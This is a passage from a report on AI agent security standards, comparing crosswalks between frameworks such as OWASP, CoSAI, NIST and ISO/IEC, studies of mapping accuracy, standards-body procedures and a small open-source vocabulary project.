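Suppose the company keeps a register of its agents, which helps it meet the Govern subcategory on inventories, and wants to find the matching ISO clause. The table doesn't show which of Govern's 19 subcategories goes with which clause. The clause that sounds closest, on identifying assets and their value, is listed under Map instead of Govern. "Recording and reporting" appears under three functions, with no indication of how its role differs between them. The table shows that the two documents cover similar topics, but it is only slightly more useful than the standard's table of contents for finding the clause that matches a particular control.

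The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025) gives more detail about each link, following NIST's method for set-theory relationships. It links Govern 1.1, on understanding and documenting legal requirements involving AI, to a control on complying with laws, regulations and contracts. The row lists the relationship as "intersects", the comparison as functional and the strength as 5 out of 10. Readers can check the relationship against the text. "Intersects" is a fair description because the control also covers contracts and laws unrelated to AI, while Govern 1.1 also asks for documentation.

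The crosswalks compare as follows:

| Crosswalk | What it links | What it states about a link | Limits its makers admit | Date or version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP and AIUC-1 | Agent risks and certification requirements | Usable in both directions | Eight areas where AIUC-1 may need more | May 2026 |
| AIVSS appendix | Agent risks and scored risks | Primary or secondary | Not one to one | Version 0.8 |
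| CSA and AIUC-1 | Single controls and AIUC-1 | No gap, partial gap or full gap | 97 full gaps are deliberate exclusions | July 2026 |
| CoSAI risk map | Risks or controls and codes in four schemes | A short reason | Best effort, not authoritative | November 2025 |
| AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894 | Whole functions and clauses | Nothing | One clause has no counterpart | Revised August 2025 |

### Dhiman's objection, tested on one row

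Dhiman argues that even an accurate link can mislead. Crosswalks between the EU AI Act, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 tend to obscure differences in the documents' legal status, what they govern, and their criteria for what counts as risky. Better wording can't remove these differences, because they are in the documents themselves.

The human oversight row in Dhiman's table can serve as a test. It links Article 14 of the AI Act to the AI RMF's Govern function and material on how people and AI work together, and to the oversight controls in ISO/IEC 42001. The test uses two agents, the invoice agent and one that assesses loan applicants' creditworthiness.

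**Legal status.** Article 14 will bind the loan agent's provider but not the invoice agent's, because only the loan agent's use is on the Act's high-risk list. The other two entries in the row are voluntary for both providers. The row looks the same for both agents, so a reader can't tell from it which provider has a legal duty.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's management system, while Article 14 applies to a particular AI system. A bank could have a sound policy that staff must supervise every agent, and that satisfies its auditor, even if the loan officer's screen offered no way to overrule the agent in use.

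The Act and the AI RMF define risk differently. Under the Act, the loan agent is high-risk because of its purpose, even if tests show that it seldom makes a harmful mistake. Users of the AI RMF map and measure risk in context, so they might rate an invoice agent that can empty the company's account as more dangerous than the loan agent. Dhiman advises companies to record the two assessments separately, so that they don't neglect a legal duty because the measured risk is low.

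The objection holds on all three points if someone reads the row as a statement of equivalence. The natural reply is that a crosswalk is only a reading aid and shouldn't be read that way. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) makes this case well. It links its advice to seventeen frameworks as a starting point for a conversation about assurance, and it says that having a control is not evidence that the control works. It marks one set of ISO codes as unverified because the standard is behind a paywall and only summaries were available. On this view, the human oversight row works because it sends readers to three texts on the same subject, and they find out how the texts differ by reading them.

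The reply is persuasive for a table that people read, but weaker when software turns the links into a score. Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes the open-source project behind OWASP's large crosswalk of generative AI risks. Visitors to its web application can select the frameworks they use, see their coverage gaps "in 60 seconds" and share a score card on LinkedIn. The application labels the score "Self-Assessed" unless the user uploads test results. The project can also export its links to companies' compliance-tracking software, and a caution about interpretation can easily be lost in the export. A user can tick the box for ISO/IEC 42001 without reading the oversight controls or comparing them with Article 14.

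Labelling each link with its legal weight would help. Galdon Clavell and colleagues sort the 18 frameworks they map to into three tiers: compliance, reference, and academic or vocabulary. The tiers show readers that a link to the AI Act carries more weight than a link to a research taxonomy. But the compliance tier puts the AI Act together with ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, which blurs the distinction between laws and voluntary certificates that Dhiman wants to preserve.

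Their link types have a similar weakness. They sensibly avoid exact matches between a harm and an activity, because these are different kinds of thing. But they use "closeMatch" to link the risk of unequal outcomes for protected groups to an ISO control on assessing a system's impact. That SKOS term implies that two concepts are interchangeable in some uses, which is hard to imagine for discrimination and an impact assessment, so "relatedMatch" would be more accurate.

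### What studies of mapping accuracy have found

No published study appears to have measured how much experts agree on the links in a crosswalk of agent risks, or what share of those links is correct. The closest evidence comes from small studies of related tasks.

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

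κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled 300 records of AI incidents with 32 kinds of response. They agreed on 92% of the records about whether "access management" applied. Both used the label rarely, so they would have agreed on 74% by chance, and kappa was (0.923 − 0.742) ÷ (1 − 0.742), or 0.70. For "safety decision frameworks", they agreed on 94% of the records, but kappa was only 0.58. When a label is rare, the percentage can be high even though agreement beyond chance is only moderate. The study tested labelling rather than mapping, but a simple percentage would overstate agreement on a crosswalk in the same way, because most pairs of entries in two large documents are unrelated.

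The most thorough test of mappings made by a language model is small. Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had a model sort 20 controls from the CSA's matrix into the categories of FAIR-CAM, a scheme that classifies controls by what they do to reduce risk. It did well on some tests and badly on others:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with one human expert | κ = 0.85 |
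| Use of categories that exist, in valid combinations | No violations of 82 rules |
| Agreement with a route through published crosswalks | 7 of 11 controls |
| Telling apart controls with similar wording but different roles | 3 of 8 pairs |
| Same answer after a rewording that kept the meaning | 79% |

In the fourth and most worrying result, the model often confused controls that *assess* a threat with controls that *resist* it, because descriptions of both mention the same threats. The difference matters a great deal in practice, since a report on forged invoices doesn't stop anyone from paying them. Voicu also gives a higher agreement figure of 0.92, but this treats three runs of the model and one human as four raters, so half of the comparisons are between runs of the same model. The test used only one expert, so it can't show whether a second would have agreed.

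The third result is harder to interpret because Voicu's comparison went from the CSA's matrix to FAIR-CAM through another set of controls, and chains of links are often unreliable. Some of the four disagreements could be faults in the crosswalks rather than the model. Voicu attributes the disagreements to ambiguity in how the same control is interpreted in different crosswalks.

Other studies also suggest that similar wording is a poor guide to which entries correspond. *Cyber Knowledge Completion Using Large Language Models* (2024) linked attacks in CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns, to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK. Matching entries by similarity alone produced more wrong links than retrieving candidates and having a language model choose among them. *AppSec Core* (2026) checked software security mappings against references that NIST publishes, using 138 pairs and shuffled references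 as a baseline. Links that a person had chosen agreed with outside references far better than links based on text similarity did. But the same person also reviewed the mappings, and nobody has measured whether a second curator would have made the same choices.

Mappings made by people can be inaccurate too. *AspisAI* (2026), a paper on software for monitoring compliance with several standards at once, compared seven of its author's links with NIST's official references. Four matched exactly. The other three pointed to different controls in the same ISO family. The paper doesn't count these as genuine errors, but an auditor who needed evidence for one particular control might. With only seven links, the true rate of exact matches could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 84%.

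*ReCon* (2026) tested eight language models on a related task, judging whether a company's policy evidence satisfied each of 93 ISO/IEC 27002 security controls. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%, and a kappa of 0.53. These were small models chosen to run on limited hardware, so the results don't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of OWASP's agent (ASI) codes to real events, but it can't show how consistently people use them. It contains 487 records of failures, vulnerabilities and demonstrated attacks. Of these, 451 have at least one ASI code, and the other 36 are marked as outside the list's scope. A second person reviewed every record but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly don't report an agreement figure. They added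 some codes later by rule, and they warn that the categories overlap and that counts of codes don't measure how common each risk is.

All of these tests need a reference to compare with, which is often another crosswalk. *SMSI* (2026), for example, treats a published crosswalk from ATT&CK to SP 800-53 as ground truth when it tests software that recommends controls. If the crosswalk contained an incorrect link, software that left it out would score lower.

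Coverage scores can also hide how partial the coverage is. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) rated frameworks on how well they address threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agent list ranked first, with 65.3% coverage, but only 14.5% of the items received the top score of 3.

### When a code changes meaning

Even a correct link can become wrong when somebody revises one of the documents. In September 2026 OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications, in which Excessive Agency moved up to number three. CoSAI had built its links on the 2025 edition, in which the same risk was LLM06. According to the ranking in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, only the first two places are unchanged. If the codes still follow the ranking, five of the seven codes in CoSAI's table now belong to different risks:

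| Code | CoSAI's linked risks | Meaning in the 2025 list | Meaning in the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Tampering with a model's source or deployment | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM04 | Data poisoning; unauthorised training data | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| LLM05 | Insecure model output | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM06 | Rogue actions; insecure integrated components | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
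| LLM10 | Denial of service | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

A developer who looked up "rogue actions" in CoSAI's map and then opened entry six of the new list would read about runaway use of computing resources. A program following the link would not detect the mismatch, because LLM06 still exists. CoSAI recorded that it used the 2025 edition, so the links are correct unless someone copies the code without the year.

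Crosswalks can take years to update. NIST published its first ISO/IEC 23894 crosswalk on 26 January 2023, using the standard's final draft. The standard came out later that year, but the revised crosswalk on NIST's list is dated 14 August 2025, more than two and a half years after the first.

A crosswalk can become outdated even when the codes and wording it cites stay the same. In spring 2026, Guilherme Junior's project had a section for readers who needed to comply with the AI Act by August 2026, and it directed those with autonomous agents to Article 14, on human oversight. When the high-risk duties were postponed that May, the deadline became out of date, but Article 14 was still the right place to look.

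GenAI Security Crosswalk runs a weekly program that checks its sources for changes. The program can flag a new OWASP edition, but someone still has to reread both entries to decide whether the link holds. For example, "system prompt leakage" in the 2025 list seems to have become "hidden context exposure", which sounds broader, so simply replacing the old code with the new one could make the mapping wrong. Under its security policy, the project promises a public correction notice if fixing a confirmed problem means substantially reworking a mapping file.

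## How do official standards bodies coordinate their work on agents?

Official bodies can keep their vocabularies aligned by commenting on each other's drafts or adopting each other's texts, so that no one has to build a crosswalk between them. They have done some of this for AI in general but have barely started on agents. In keynote slides for a 2026 summit of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), Schlenoff wrote that, as of February, "no consensus standards yet exist for agents". Most official work specific to agents is still drafts and advice.

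### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States, and companies take part by sending experts through them. A standard normally goes through six stages:

1. A national body proposes the work, and the committee's members vote on it, usually over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting have to agree, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five have to supply experts.
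2. A working group of those experts writes a draft.
3. The committee's members comment on the draft for 8 to 16 weeks. The working group has to deal with every comment, and may send out a second draft.
4. National bodies vote on a Draft International Standard over 12 weeks and can still ask for changes.
5. They vote yes or no on a final draft over 8 weeks. The committee can skip this vote if the previous draft passed and needs no technical changes.
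6. ISO and IEC publish the standard, and review it at least every five years.

A Draft International Standard needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Abstentions don't count. Suppose 30 countries vote, all of them participating members. Twenty votes in favour satisfy the first condition, but the draft fails because the ten against are a third of the total. It needs at least 23 in favour, so eight countries that objected to its definition of "agent" could block it by voting against it.

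Committees choose a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months for a project, and ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. Vocabulary can take longer. SC 42 began work in 2018 on ISO/IEC 22989, the standard that defines "AI agent", and ISO and IEC published it in July 2022. A committee that wants to publish sooner can produce a Technical Specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard, or a Technical Report, which contains no requirements.

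Other bodies decide differently. The IETF has no national members and takes no formal votes. A working group's chairs judge whether the group has reached "rough consensus", which allows some disagreement to remain as long as the group has considered the objections. ETSI, a European body that began in telecommunications, can publish a technical specification once one of its committees approves it, but a full European standard also needs a vote by national bodies.

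### Liaisons and borrowed texts

A liaison lets one organisation take part in another's drafting without a vote. ISO and IEC have three categories. Category A liaisons contribute to most of a committee's work, category B liaisons only receive information about it, and category C liaisons take part in a single working group. Category A and C liaisons can send experts to read early drafts and propose wording. OWASP's AI Exchange, a volunteer project, has influenced official drafts through a liaison. Committees inside ISO and IEC also have liaisons with each other, as SC 42 does with the committee on information security.

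The main advantage of liaison for aligning terms is that experts can catch conflicts before a standard is published. Suppose a draft uses "agent identity" to mean the account an agent logs in with, while another organisation uses it to mean proof of who operates the agent. A liaison expert can point this out while fixing it only takes editing one sentence. After publication, the difference needs a crosswalk row with an explanation, and the committee may not reopen the text for years.

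Standards bodies can go further by adopting another body's text. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations with a joint AI committee called JTC 21, adopted ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard in 2023. European and international readers therefore have the same definition of "AI agent", and nobody has to map one definition to another. But adoption only works when both bodies have the same aim for the standard. JTC 21 is writing its own quality management standard to support the EU AI Act because ISO/IEC 42001 is mostly about how an organisation manages AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the Act is about protecting people's health, safety and rights.

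Public comment is a weaker form of coordination. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) came from a threat modelling subgroup of its community group on AI identity. The foundation has relevant expertise because it writes widely used standards for logging in to websites, but responding to the request did not give it a role in drafting.

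### NIST's consultations in 2026

NIST can publish guidance without an international vote, but it also takes part in bodies that require one. It isn't neutral in those bodies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include helping industry develop voluntary standards and working with NIST staff "to ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

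The centre has had three names. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration overhauled it, according to CIO Dive, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The current name, CAISSI, already appeared on the incident guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in mid-October 2026. The change probably follows from the September order on "super intelligence", but the centre's page gives no date or reason for it. Older documents keep the old name, so anyone searching for the centre's work on agents needs to use both acronyms.

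On 8 January 2026, the centre began its consultation on agents with a request for information on security. It asked developers, users and researchers to send examples and recommendations by 9 March.

Counts of the replies differ. Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 930 comments, based on the public docket. NIST (2026) told a workshop in May that it had received "over 500 responses", while the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* counts over 80 substantive ones. The docket's total may include duplicates and irrelevant submissions, because the Federal Register notice (2026) contained a request to submit only once and a commitment to post relevant comments. NIST's figure is the safer one for the number of responses, and the institute's is a better guide to how many contained detailed proposals.

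The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing documents instead of starting a new framework. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Amazon, Microsoft and many others wanted profiles or overlays for agents on top of the AI RMF and SP 800-53. Anthropic and Microsoft also said that existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The October definition of a "control incident" partly fills that gap. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May, reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

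NIST announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, while the request was still open. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) explains what its three pillars involve:

- For industry-led standards, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines that standards committees can draw on.
- For open-source protocols, it tries to remove barriers that stop agents from different makers working together. The National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects.
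- For research, it studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests. Some of these tests try to hijack an agent under realistic conditions.

A separate NIST concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, open for comment until 2 April, outlined a possible demonstration project using existing technology. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists the standards under consideration, including the Model Context Protocol and OAuth, a common way to give software limited access to an account. The project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. It could help the company control what its own invoice agent may do, but not decide whether to trust an unknown agent that claims to represent a supplier.

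NIST also planned online listening sessions for April on obstacles to adopting AI in healthcare, finance and education. It particularly wanted to hear from people who buy, test or integrate these systems. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) quotes Stevie Bergman of the centre as saying that adopters need help judging which system suits their use. A buyer has this problem when two vendors' test reports use different labels.

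NIST staff then began a series of articles on agent identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher and Galluzzo, 2026), published in August, argues for a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October, offers principles for designing such systems. Both are purely informative blog posts.

### Which outputs have appeared

| Output | Position by early December 2026 |
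|---|---|
| Summary of responses on agent security | Published in May |
| Guidance on agent identity | Concept paper and two articles |
| Incident practices with definitions | Published in October, voluntary |
| Taxonomy of attacks, with an index for agents | Draft published on 9 November, open for comment until 18 December |
| Control overlay for agents | On the project page as updated on 20 October, a planned use case with no draft |
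| Agent interoperability profile | No sign of one in NIST's announcements |

The missing overlay matters most to security teams, because it would give them an official link between attacks on agents and the controls in SP 800-53. In January, NIST (2026) described how its staff map the attacks in its taxonomy to controls, identify the controls that an organisation should already have, and tailor controls to a particular use. Each entry would include the code of the relevant attack, so the overlay would contain a small crosswalk and instructions for applying each control.

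NIST's plan has five volumes, and the one on agents comes last. That order makes some sense, because an agent overlay needs names for agent attacks, and the new agent index to the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) can supply them. The paper presents this taxonomy as a basis for other standards and practice guides. An overlay that cited the 2025 edition would lack the new index's codes.

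NIST's schedule has slipped, though. It first aimed to publish a draft of one overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target for the first two volumes, an overview and an overlay for predictive AI, to the quarter ending in June. The October version of *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) still lists only a concept paper and an annotated outline. NIST intends to finish all five volumes in 2027, "pending available resources".

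The outline also suggests that the agent overlay may be modest. It has a table of eleven example controls for predictive AI, and none of the examples changes what the control requires. Each adds to the discussion that accompanies the control, and one also recommends a value for a setting that organisations normally choose themselves. For AC-6, least privilege, the added discussion extends the idea of minimum access to "users, services, models, and pipelines". If the agent overlay follows this pattern, the company will still have the same AC-6, with better advice on what access an invoice agent needs.

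NIST assumes that users of an overlay already have a risk management process and NIST's "moderate" set of security controls. A small firm without these couldn't use the agent volume right away. A trade group for app developers warned NIST more generally that guidance written for the largest cloud companies would shut out small developers.

NIST doesn't appear to have promised an "AI Agent Interoperability Profile", although Meta Intelligence, a technology vendor, writes that NIST planned to release one in the last quarter of 2026, with a route to certification. In its February announcement, NIST promised only "research, guidelines, and further deliverables", and its list of AI news to early December includes no such profile. Meta Intelligence also names the wrong three pillars and dates NIST's Generative AI Profile a year late. Buyers have reason to be sceptical of any vendor that advertises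 its agent as ready for the interoperability profile.

### Work in the other bodies

SC 42's main contributions, ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 42001, cover AI in general. Both apply to a company that uses agents, but neither was written in response to today's agents. In 2025 the committee added ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, on the bodies that audit organizations against ISO/IEC 42001.

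JTC 21's draft quality management standard, prEN 18286, entered public enquiry in October 2025. It sets requirements for companies that provide high-risk AI, so it will matter for some agents but not for the invoice agent.

ETSI's EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, from design to end of life. Like an ISO standard, it separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). ETSI wrote it for AI systems generally, but much of it is relevant to agents because it covers threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

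The IETF's work is narrower. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two IETF working groups. AI Preferences (AIPREF) is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, such as whether developers may train models on it. Web Bot Auth is developing a cryptographic way for automated visitors to identify themselves to websites. These groups define terms as necessary for their own protocols, but they aren't trying to produce a general vocabulary of agent risks.

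Community groups, which anyone can join, do much of the W3C's work on agents. Their reports are not W3C standards. In February 2026, one group published a draft of WebMCP, which specifies how a web page can offer tools directly to an agent in the browser. Another, the AI Agent Protocol Community Group, works on how agents find, identify and cooperate with each other.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deploying it, decide which actions need human approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for their agents' behaviour.

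| Body | Document | Stage | Main function | Specific to agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | ISO/IEC 22989 | Published in 2022 | Defines terms | No |
| SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | States requirements | No |
| JTC 21 | prEN 18286 | Public enquiry began in October 2025 | States requirements | No |
| ETSI | EN 304 223 | Published in January 2026 | States requirements | No |
| IETF | AIPREF and Web Bot Auth documents | In development in October 2026 | Specify protocols | Partly. They cover crawlers and other bots too |
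| W3C community group | WebMCP | Draft report in February 2026 | Specifies an interface | Yes |
| Singapore | Framework for agentic AI | Published in January 2026 | Advises | Yes |

National standards bodies have voted only on documents about AI in general, and the documents specific to agents are community drafts or government advice. A company that wants a formal standard for its invoice agent has to use a general one and work out for itself how that standard applies to the agent's tools and memory.

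### Where the work divides and where it overlaps

Flanagan finds less direct duplication between the IETF and the W3C than one might expect, because groups with "AI" in their descriptions often work on different problems. AIPREF doesn't enforce publishers' preferences or identify the crawlers that visit a site. Web Bot Auth complements it by dealing with identification.

Suppose the invoice agent visits a supplier's website to collect a bill. Web Bot Auth could let the site check which operator the agent belongs to. The page could use WebMCP to offer the agent a "download invoice" tool, and the site could use an AIPREF statement to say that the page should not be used to train a model. ISO/IEC 42001 would cover how the company manages the agent, and a NIST overlay would help the company choose controls. All five could apply to the same visit without contradicting each other.

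This is encouraging, but the IETF and the W3C may find it easier than most to coordinate because they have long worked on neighbouring parts of the web. Flanagan points out that ISO, OASIS, the OpenID Foundation, the Linux Foundation and others are also active. A week earlier, Flanagan had written about two groups that were both looking at how to discover AI agents. Within the IETF, dozens of individual drafts on agents also compete with each other.

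NIST, the OpenID Foundation, Web Bot Auth and the W3C's agent protocol group are all working on identity, the most crowded subject. Some of them are working on different problems. A website operator may want to know which company runs a visiting bot, while that company wants to know which employee authorised the agent and for what task. An agent could pass the website's check and still have no authority to make the payment it requests.

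Dividing work by layer therefore prevents duplicate protocols better than duplicate vocabulary. The standards for every layer need terms for the agent, its operator and its permissions, and each group tends to define them for its own purpose. Liaisons between the groups would be most useful for agreeing on these definitions.

### Are formal bodies too slow?

Gary Phipps of Helmet Security, a start-up selling security for agents, thinks NIST will publish too late to help. In remarks carried by longform.social, Phipps says the AI RMF took roughly two years, during which generative AI appeared and spread. PYMNTS quotes Phipps describing NIST's response to agents as "more RFIs, more listening sessions, more convening".

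Phipps's figure is slightly high. NIST issued its first request for information on the AI RMF in July 2021 and published the framework eighteen months later. But the late overlays and the four years SC 42 spent on its vocabulary support the complaint. MITRE now updates its catalogue of attacks every month. By the time a formal committee agrees on a name for an attack, security teams may have years of incident reports that use a different name.

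Defenders of the consensus process usually say that it gives a text its authority. When competing companies and dozens of countries have agreed on a definition, a buyer can put it in a contract without seeming to favour one vendor's wording. Objections during drafting can also expose mistakes. Trade groups add that acting early has drawbacks. TechNet, which represents technology companies, told NIST that premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which work best. Its members have an interest in delay because they would have to follow any mandates. The warning is also a weak argument against a voluntary draft that NIST can revise.

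Limited resources, which NIST itself gave as a caveat, and its decision to develop the overlays one at a time are more likely explanations for its delays than the need for consensus. NIST needs no national vote to publish a draft overlay, and Singapore published its framework while NIST was still collecting comments.

A standards body can publish early and seek wider agreement afterwards, as ETSI did with its AI security standard. The British government published a code of practice on AI security in January 2025. ETSI turned it into a technical specification by April and, after national bodies had voted, published a revised version as a full European standard in January 2026. Developers therefore had a text to work from about nine months before the full standard was published. ETSI could move quickly partly because the British government had already consulted on the code.

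In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let JTC 21 publish some delayed standards straight after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual second vote. This takes months off the schedule, but national bodies lose their last chance to reject changes made in response to the enquiry. That loss would matter less for a list of agent risks than for requirements that companies may have to build into their products.

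## How do open-source and practitioner communities maintain shared terms?

Open-source and practitioner communities can change a definition within a day because no national bodies have to vote on it. Most keep their documents on GitHub, a website for developing software together. Someone who spots a problem can open an issue (a public note about it) or a pull request (a proposed edit that anyone can inspect line by line). A maintainer, often a volunteer, discusses the edit and either merges it into the document or rejects it. Maintainers occasionally publish a numbered release so that other people can cite a fixed text.

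Suppose an engineer at the company with the invoice agent wants OWASP's AI Exchange, a free guide to AI security, to mention false supplier records as an example of memory poisoning. The engineer could edit the page and submit the change, open an issue, write to the project's leaders or apply to join the authors' closed chat channel. OWASP asks contributors not to promote commercial products, to disclose any connection to a tool or article they cite, and to label substantial use of AI.

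### Who wrote OWASP's agent list

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications came from its GenAI Security Project. John Sotiropoulos, of the British IT company Kainos, chaired the work on the list, and Keren Katz co-led it. Volunteers first published a longer taxonomy of agent threats in February 2025. They released the ten-entry list that December, along with an update to the taxonomy so that the two would match. The ten months between the taxonomy and the list is short compared with the four years SC 42 spent on its vocabulary, though SC 42 had to define terms for all of AI.

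The volunteers published an early draft, collected comments and passed the text to a board of expert reviewers. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report thousands of comments and hundreds of contributors, while OWASP's press release reports over a hundred contributors. Neither contributor count shows how many people wrote or changed an entry.

Eleven of the reviewers are named. Apostol Vassilev is from NIST, and Vasilios Mavroudis and Josh Collier are from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. Six more work for companies that sell AI, cloud or security products: Hyrum Anderson (Cisco), Egor Pushkin (Oracle), Peter Bryan and Dan Jones (Microsoft), Matt Saner (Amazon Web Services) and Michael Bargury (Zenity). The other two are Alejandro Saucedo of the Institute for Ethical AI and Chris Hughes, whose employer is not given.

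People at these companies see attacks on agents before most others do, so a board without them would probably have produced a worse list. But their employers also sell protection against the listed risks. Bargury, who praised the list as a "shared language" in OWASP's launch publicity, was one of its reviewers and co-leads OWASP's scoring system for agents, so the praise was less independent than it looked. These ties don't show that any vendor shaped an entry to suit a product. Showing that would require comparing the public draft with the final text and finding out who asked for each change.

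OWASP is a nonprofit foundation with corporate supporters, and at the launch Sotiropoulos and colleagues invited sponsors, contributors and reviewers. A sponsor that also employs a reviewer can influence the project in two ways, so it would help readers if OWASP listed sponsors and reviewers' employers in the same place.

### CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance

CoSAI is an open project of the standards consortium OASIS Open. Technology companies sponsor it, and its working groups keep their drafts on GitHub, where outsiders can propose changes. Some people contribute to both CoSAI and OWASP. Saner, for instance, is a leader in CoSAI and a reviewer of OWASP's agent list. People who work in both groups can notice clashing terms without a formal liaison, but the overlap also means that agreement between two lists may not be independent confirmation.

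The CSA writes its own documents and also takes over ones that companies started. According to BriefGlance's *CSAI Foundation Bolsters Agentic AI Security with New Standards, Acquisitions*, a CSA subsidiary acquired two specifications for agents, Autonomous Action Runtime Management from Vanta and the Agentic Trust Framework from MassiveScale.AI. Josh Woodruff led the Agentic Trust Framework before the acquisition and still does. A buyer judging how independent such a document is from the company that started it therefore needs to know who edits it as well as who owns it.

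### A small vocabulary project

In spring 2026, the GitHub developer aeoess started agent-governance-vocabulary. Six systems for controlling what agents may do had different names for the same things, and the founding *Proposal* proposed keeping those names and adding a shared list. Its terms describe parts of controls, not risks. For example, `spend_limit` is a budget ceiling, and `max_delegation_depth` is the number of times one agent can pass authority to another. The first draft had 34 terms, and the developer expected about 50.

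Each system has one crosswalk file that links its own names to the shared ones. Linking *n* systems directly to each other takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, which is 15 for six systems and 45 for ten, while linking each system to a central list takes only six or ten. However, comparing two systems through the central list means chaining two links, which is safe only for some kinds of link.

The project has three rules for contributors. They must submit a finished file, not a comment describing a possible mapping. Every mapping needs a source that others can check, such as a section of a specification or a response from a running service. If a system has nothing that corresponds to a shared term, the file must contain `no_mapping` and a reason, because a blank would be ambiguous.

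One contribution shows how the rules work in practice. kenneives (2026), in *feat(crosswalk): add AgentGraph crosswalk file*, submitted a file for AgentGraph, a service that scans software for security faults and issues a signed score and a grade from A to F. It has one exact match, and the remaining entries are all `no_mapping`. Some of them are:

| Shared term | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `security_posture` | Exact | AgentGraph issues signed security scans of code |
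| `passport_grade` | `no_mapping` | AgentGraph grades a piece of code, while this term is for the grade of an agent |
| `entity_continuity` | `no_mapping` | AgentGraph follows the history of code, not the identity of an agent |
| `wallet_state` | `no_mapping` | Another system, InsumerAPI, issues this |

The second row is the most useful because the two systems both give grades and so appear to match. A company might read an A for its invoice agent's code as an A for the agent itself. The last row is there only because AgentGraph doesn't offer the function. Both rows have the same label, so software that reads the labels but not the reasons can't distinguish a misleading similarity from a missing feature.

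kenneives ran the project's validator, a program that checks crosswalk files automatically, and it found no errors. The owner, aeoess, then compared the file with AgentGraph's live service and found one. The file listed a field called `score`, but the service returns two separate fields, `trust_score` and `security_score`. The owner didn't consider this serious enough to hold up the contribution and merged it on 8 May 2026, and kenneives promised to fix the field in the next revision. So the validator had passed a file that didn't match the service it described. Anthropic's Claude Code had generated at least part of the submission, according to a note on it, which makes the owner's check against the live service all the more valuable.

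The exact match is also not yet evidence of a common language, because the shared vocabulary lists AgentGraph as the only system that issues `security_posture` in production. The match shows that the term describes AgentGraph well. It would become evidence of a common language if a second system mapped to the term and someone found that both systems used it with the same meaning.

The project was still small at that point, with files for at least six systems and GitHub's shared numbering of issues and pull requests at 89. Its owner, aeoess, had a great deal of control. In April, *crosswalk(sint): promote entity_continuity to signal_types* (aeoess, 2026) changed the file of another system, SINT, and aeoess merged it the same day with nobody else taking part in the discussion. There was a good reason for the change, since SINT had just added a feature that turned a `no_mapping` into a real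 link, and aeoess had told SINT's maintainer the change would come. But it shows that the owner can alter what the project records about somebody else's system without a second person's approval. Under the founding proposal, aeoess was also to publish the file for APS, one of the six systems, and invite the others to write theirs, which suggests that the person who maintains the shared terms also works on one of the systems they describe.

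In the same change, aeoess thought `close_match` would be the accurate label for another term, but the validator doesn't allow that label, so the entry stayed at `partial`.

### How the foundations behind agent protocols decide

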